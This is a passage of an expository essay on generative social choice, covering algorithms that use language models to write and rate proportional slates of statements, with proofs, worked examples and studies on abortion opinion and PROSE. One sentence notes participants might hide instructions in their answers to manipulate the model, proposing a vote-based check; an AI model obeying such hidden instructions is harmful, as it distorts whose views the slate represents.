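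BJR avoids the cycle by using the same threshold for everyone. Suppose each nurse rates the three policies 2, 1 and 0, from best to worst, and the home's statement recommends the mandate (M). Fairness and Self-Direction both prefer voluntary vaccination (V). Fairness rates V at 1 and M at 0, while Self-Direction rates V at 2 and M at 1. To have a claim, they would need a threshold higher than both their ratings of M and no higher than either of their ratings of V. It would have to be above 1 and also at most 1, so they have no claim. This method requires comparing ratings between people, as max-min does.

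### Building the slate one statement at a time

The algorithm is greedy, meaning it makes the best available choice in each round without planning ahead. It uses the writing query to get the statement that n/k of the remaining people could rate most highly, adds it to the slate, and uses the rating query to find the n/k people who like it best. It then sets those people aside and repeats with the rest.

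The nine staff members whose votes illustrated the Schulze rule might give these ratings on a scale from 0 to 6:

| Staff | M | T | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Two | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Three | 4 | 0 | 6 |

On a slate of three statements, each represents three people. In the first round, the third-highest rating is 6 for M, 6 for V and 4 for weekly tests (T). Suppose the writing query returns M, and the algorithm sets aside three of its four supporters. In the second round, three people still rate V at 6, so it joins the slate. The last three people are one supporter of M and the two supporters of T. All of them rate T at least 4, but the query searches every possible text. If all three would rate a policy of weekly tests only for unvaccinated staff at 5, that policy takes the last place on the slate. All nine people then have a statement that they rate 5 or 6, whereas the Schulze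 rule elected only the mandate.

The proof that the slate always satisfies BJR starts with any group of at least n/k people who would all rate some statement α at least ϑ. At the start of the first round in which the algorithm sets aside a member of this group, the whole group is still there, so the writing query could return α. The statement it does return must do at least as well, which means at least n/k of the remaining people rate it at least ϑ. Everyone the algorithm sets aside in that round therefore rates the new statement at least ϑ, including at least one member of the group.

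### When the writing query sees only some of the people

Prompt length is limited, so for a large population each writing query can include only some of the people. Suppose a query can include at most (n/k)(1 − 1/k) people, which is 16 if 100 people share five statements. Fish and colleagues prove that no algorithm can then guarantee BJR, however many queries it makes. In their counterexample, everybody likes one popular statement, but for every group of 16 there is also a statement that only its members like. The query may return the narrow statement each time, because the people included like both equally. Five narrow statements satisfy at most 80 people, so at least 20 like nothing on the slate, although they all like the popular statement.

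If each writing query can include n/k people, an algorithm can restore the guarantee by trying every possible group of that size. But 100 people can form about 5 × 10²⁰ groups of 20, and no algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Even when each query can include an eighth of the population, guaranteeing BJR takes at least (2/k)e^(n/(12k)) writing queries, or about 3 × 10³⁵ for 10,000 people and ten statements.

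These worst cases need a vast number of statements, each appealing to one arbitrary group and nobody else. Real opinions have more structure. If views on vaccination ran along a single line from lenient to strict, a statement that pleased both ends would also please the middle. The VC dimension, a measure of complexity from learning theory, quantifies this structure. Here it is the size d of the largest set of people such that, for every subset, some statement gets at least some threshold rating from everyone in that subset and none of the others. If opinions and statements are points in three-dimensional space and ratings fall with distance, d is 4.

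When d is finite, a modified algorithm runs in polynomial time and satisfies BJR with probability at least 1 − p. In each round it draws a random sample of people and writes a statement for those in the sample who do not yet have one. The sample size is on the order of

k⁴(d + log(k/p)),

which does not depend on the size of the population.

A limit on the length of statements is enough to make d finite. English has fewer than a million words, so there are fewer than 10^(6w) statements of w words. A group of d people has 2^d subsets, and there must be enough statements to pick out each one. Fish and colleagues therefore bound d by w × log₂(10⁶), or about 20 per word. For 50-word statements this is just under 1,000. (One statement can pick out several subsets at different thresholds, but allowing for this raises the bound only to 1,006.)

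The required samples are very large, however. The proof uses a sample of 16Ck⁴(d + log(k/p)) people, where C is an unspecified constant. For five statements (k = 5) and a one-in-a-million risk of failure (p = 10⁻⁶), this is about 190,000 × C people when d is 4, and about 10 million × C when the only restriction on statements is a 50-word limit. The theorem shows that the sample given to the writing query need not grow with the population, but it doesn't show that a small sample is enough.

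### Five statements about abortion

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tested the method on US opinion about abortion. They recruited 100 people who matched the population by gender and 2020 presidential vote. The participants answered open questions, summarized their position in three sentences, and rated how well five sample statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally").

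For the rating query, GPT-4o predicted a person's rating of the fifth sample statement from their other answers, including their ratings of the other four. The predictions were off by 0.93 on average on the seven-point scale. When two true ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time. The figure was still 83.3 per cent when both ratings were of the same statement, so the predictions did not depend only on which statements were popular.

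The writing query was harder because GPT-4o did not respond well to changes in r when a single prompt contained the whole task. The researchers therefore used clustering to find groups of people with similar views, had the model write a statement for each group, and kept the one with the best predicted ratings. They instructed the model to leave out anything on which the group fundamentally disagreed. They tested the writing step on random groups of four people. In 79 per cent of cases, the best of four generated statements had a higher minimum rating than any statement the four members had written. But the same model predicted these ratings, so a text that benefited from the model's errors would also have scored well.

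Three of the five statements on the final slate say in very similar terms that abortion should be legal and a woman's own choice. Another says it should be illegal in most cases. The last says abortion should not be used as birth control but should be allowed after rape or incest or when the mother's life is in danger, and it also calls for better education.

A new sample of 100 people then rated these statements. The researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Under this matching, 54 people felt "exceptionally" represented and 30 felt "excellently" represented. The average rating was 5.31, and only one person gave a rating below the middle of the scale.

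These ratings come from people who had no part in writing the slate, which makes them much stronger evidence than the model's predictions. But they do not show that the algorithm was essential, because GPT-4o also wrote a slate from a single prompt containing the first sample's answers. That slate represented 78 of the 100 people excellently or exceptionally, with an average rating of 5.15.

Fish and colleagues also looked for violations of BJR by comparing the two slates. For each slate, they searched for the largest group of people who all rated some statement on the other slate at or above a certain level but rated their own statement below it. The largest such group had five members for the algorithm's slate and nine for the single prompt's, while a violation would need 20. The test covers only statements that people had rated, so it cannot rule out violations involving other statements.

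The slates also show the difference between representing people in proportion and covering the range of views. About eight people in the first sample were closest to the view that abortion should be legal in the first trimester and restricted afterwards. The algorithm's slate has no statement for them, because a group needs 20 members to get one. The single-prompt slate includes such a position. The three similar statements are useful to a reader who wants to know how opinion divides, but one of them plus the missing view would be more useful to a reader who wants an Overton answer.

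For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants vote on each other's statements alongside the generated slate. The organizers would adopt the slate only if none of the participants' statements revealed a violation of BJR. This would catch some of the model's errors and some attempts by participants to manipulate the model with instructions hidden in their answers.

### A word budget and imperfect queries

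In a sequel to *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) replace the fixed number of statements with a word budget. If n people share B words, each person controls B/n words, and a statement of c words needs the support of cn/B people. The algorithm can then write one long statement for a large group or several short ones for parts of it. If nine people hold a view and one holds the opposite, the revised axiom requires nine-tenths of the words to go to the larger group. Giving both views equal space would mislead readers about how common they are.

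The sequel also drops the assumption that the model answers perfectly. It allows four kinds of error:

- Predicted ratings may be wrong by up to β.
- The statement that the writing query returns may have only a fraction γ of the supporters that the best one would have.
- Those supporters may rate it up to δ lower than the level that the algorithm asked for.
- The query may match only the best statement within a fraction μ of the word limit, because GPT-4o tends to write less than its limit allows.

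The theorem says that the slate still satisfies a weaker version of the axiom, with the parameters

(2β + δ, 1/(γμ)).

The first number is how many rating levels a group can lose, and the second is how many times larger than its normal share a group must be to have a claim.

The prediction error β counts twice because the rating query can underestimate one statement and overestimate another. Suppose there is a statement that every member of a group rates ϑ. The writing query may return one that they rate only ϑ − δ, and the rating query may underestimate that rating by β, so the algorithm may not detect the group's support until it has lowered its standard to ϑ − δ − β. By then it may already have matched a member of the group to another statement whose rating it overestimated by β. That member's true rating of the matched statement could be as low as ϑ − δ − 2β.

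With β = δ = 1, γ = 0.8 and μ = 0.9, a group can lose 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 rating levels and must be 1/(0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 1.39 times as large. Among 100 people, a statement that takes up a fifth of the budget would normally need a group of 20, but now needs 28. If all 28 would rate some such statement 6 on the scale from the abortion study, the slate is guaranteed to include a statement that at least one of them rates 3 or higher. If 3 is the highest rating they would all give any such statement, the theorem guarantees only a rating of at least 0, which is already the lowest possible.

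Even these figures are optimistic, because they set β to 1. The average error in the abortion study was 0.93, but β has to cover the largest error for any person and any statement. If β were 3, the guarantee would rule nothing out on a seven-point scale. A different algorithm could remove little of this weakness. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on 2β + δ. With the same γ and μ, no algorithm can guarantee a group-size factor as low as 1.11 for a slate of five statements, or 1.36 for a slate of 50.

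In simulations with random errors, the slates came much closer to proportionality than the theorem guarantees in the worst case. But with β = δ = 1 and γ = μ = 0.85, the most thorough version of the algorithm still violated the exact axiom in 45 of 100 cases.

### PROSE

PROSE, the system that Boehmer and colleagues built on this algorithm, needs only a piece of text from each person and a word limit. They tested it on three sets of 80 drug reviews, with a limit of 160 words per slate, and on comments by 41 people about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, with a limit of 164 words. In one comparison, they gave GPT-4o everyone's texts in a single prompt and asked for a proportional slate. In another, the prompt included only the topic. The table shows the average rating, from 1 to 6, that people would give the statement assigned to them, and in brackets the share of 100 test statements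 that exposed a violation of the axiom.

| Dataset | PROSE | One prompt, with texts | One prompt, topic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings equally common | 3.42 (19%) | 2.76 (65%) | 2.58 (68%) |
| Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | 3.87 (14%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.77 (41%) |
| Weight-loss drug | 3.39 (10%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.15 (19%) |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 (5%) | 3.06 (13%) | 2.54 (32%) |

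PROSE scored highest on every dataset, but GPT-4o predicted these scores and no person rated the slates. The scoring prompt was longer than the one PROSE used to choose its statements. Boehmer and colleagues checked both prompts against real votes by 51 participants in the Bowling Green discussion. With each prompt, the predictions for 84 per cent of participants were higher on average for comments they had voted for than for comments they had voted against. The strength of this difference for each participant was only weakly correlated between the two prompts (0.13), so PROSE was not simply choosing statements that the scoring prompt would rate highly. Both sets of predictions still came from the same model and could share its biases.

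The evaluation also gave each side an advantage. The test statements came from PROSE's own run, so PROSE had already had the chance to choose them. But the scoring matched people optimally to the single-prompt statements, while keeping PROSE's own matching. Boehmer and colleagues estimate that rematching would have raised PROSE's average by about 15 per cent.

The slates are less impressive than the scores. Six of the 19 statements for Bowling Green are about traffic, including "Bowling Green desperately needs better traffic solutions." One of the birth control slates ends with "Disappointing." This happens because a short statement can get very high ratings from a few people before a longer one has enough support. Once the algorithm has set those people aside, the longer statement may never get enough support.

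### Choosing whom to simulate

PROSE took 31 to 65 minutes per slate, which is too slow for a chatbot. Milli and colleagues proposed a quicker alternative, simulation-augmented generation, in *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* (2026). When a user asks a contested question, the system picks a relevant population, simulates some of its members, and combines their answers into a reply.

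*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) shows how to choose k people to simulate from a pool of n. A small model first predicts where each person's answer would lie in a space in which similar views are close together. Each person then gets a budget of 1. The algorithm draws a circle around every predicted answer and widens all the circles at the same rate. As soon as the people inside a circle have a combined n/k left, the algorithm selects the person at its centre and deducts a total of n/k from the budgets of the people inside. The system then simulates only the k people selected.

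A group that makes up ℓ/k of the population is entitled to ℓ of the k answers, and the closer its members' views are to each other, the closer the answers must be to those views. Errors in the simulations and in the predicted positions weaken the guarantee. It also compares the chosen answers only with those that members of the population would give, whereas BJR covers every possible statement.

The pool can be much smaller than the population, because its size has to grow only with the logarithm of the population's. For 8 billion people and ten answers, with a 5 per cent risk of failure, about 9,000 simulated people are enough if groups must exceed their normal share by four percentage points. (Kraiczy and colleagues give this figure for three points, but their formula then yields about 16,000.)

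In tests on political questions and personal advice with three to ten simulated people, the method met the proportionality condition more often than random selection or ordinary clustering did. The condition failed more often as the number of simulated people rose, and no real people judged the answers.

Proportionality can leave out a view, as another example shows. About 80 per cent of the simulated people said that pension funds may consider ethics when they invest. With four answers, a group needs 25 per cent of the people to have a claim to an answer, so the opponents had no claim. Random selection and clustering both included an opponent and failed the condition, because this left the large majority with too few answers.

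### Values as voters

A group of people's proportional share depends on how many people are in it, but the number of values depends on how someone divides them up. In VISPA's oil-rig example, the three values with similar reasons for saving the babies could together be entitled to half the slate. If a developer split one of them in two, their share would rise to four-sevenths. The theorem would still hold, but it would guarantee proportionality to the selector's list of values.

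A developer could give the values unequal weights, but would have to justify them. If the weights come from the number of people who hold each value, the system might as well use those people as voters. VISPA's relevance scores measure how closely a value relates to the question, not how much of the answer should reflect it.

BJR matters only when the slate has fewer statements than values, so that some values have to share a statement. If there are as many statements as values, each value is large enough to qualify for a statement on its own, and BJR requires that it get the one that expresses it best. A good set of value-conditioned responses already does this.

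BJR also relies on comparable ratings. A model has to supply the ratings for values, and if it rated statements more generously for Security than for Fairness, that alone could make a slate pass or fail.

### Merging the slate into one answer

Users usually expect a single reply, but the theorems concern separate statements. Kraiczy and colleagues leave merging the chosen answers to future work. Whether the guarantee still holds for the merged reply depends on how the composing model uses those answers.

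It survives if the reply keeps each statement intact and says whom it represents. The reply could say that a third of the staff want a mandate, a third want vaccination to be voluntary, and a third want weekly tests for unvaccinated colleagues. Everyone can still find the statement that represents them. Giving the shares also makes repetition unnecessary, so the three similar statements about abortion could become one, with a note that about three-fifths of people hold this view.

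Joining the statements without attribution is riskier. Boehmer and colleagues point out that if people's ratings of two statements add up when the statements are joined, their axiom implies a stronger one, under which large groups can claim several statements. Adding the ratings is plausible for separate proposals, such as better roads and faster internet, but fails when the statements conflict. A nurse who gives voluntary vaccination a 6 and a mandate a 0 would not give a 6 to a paragraph in favor of both.

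If the composing model rewrites the slate freely, the guarantee no longer applies. The model could drop a statement, blur two together, or give half the paragraph to a view that a tenth of the people hold. A developer could measure this distortion by counting the words given to each view and asking people how well the paragraph represents them.

A single recommendation is a slate with k = 1. BJR then requires almost nothing, because only the whole population is large enough to have a claim. Suppose all nine staff members would rate a mandate with generous exemptions at 3, while four rate the strict mandate at 6 and two rate it at 0. The strict mandate still satisfies BJR, and would even if only one person rated it 6. The greedy algorithm does better than BJR requires here, since with k = 1 it maximizes the lowest rating and would choose the mandate with exemptions.

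Chooi and colleagues draw the same distinction between a slate and a single statement. A slate can protect minorities even if no statement expresses common ground, because each group gets its own statement. With a single statement, a minority needs some power to block it, which their proportional veto core provides. Their method also requires less of the language model, which only has to produce random drafts rather than find the best possible text for a group.
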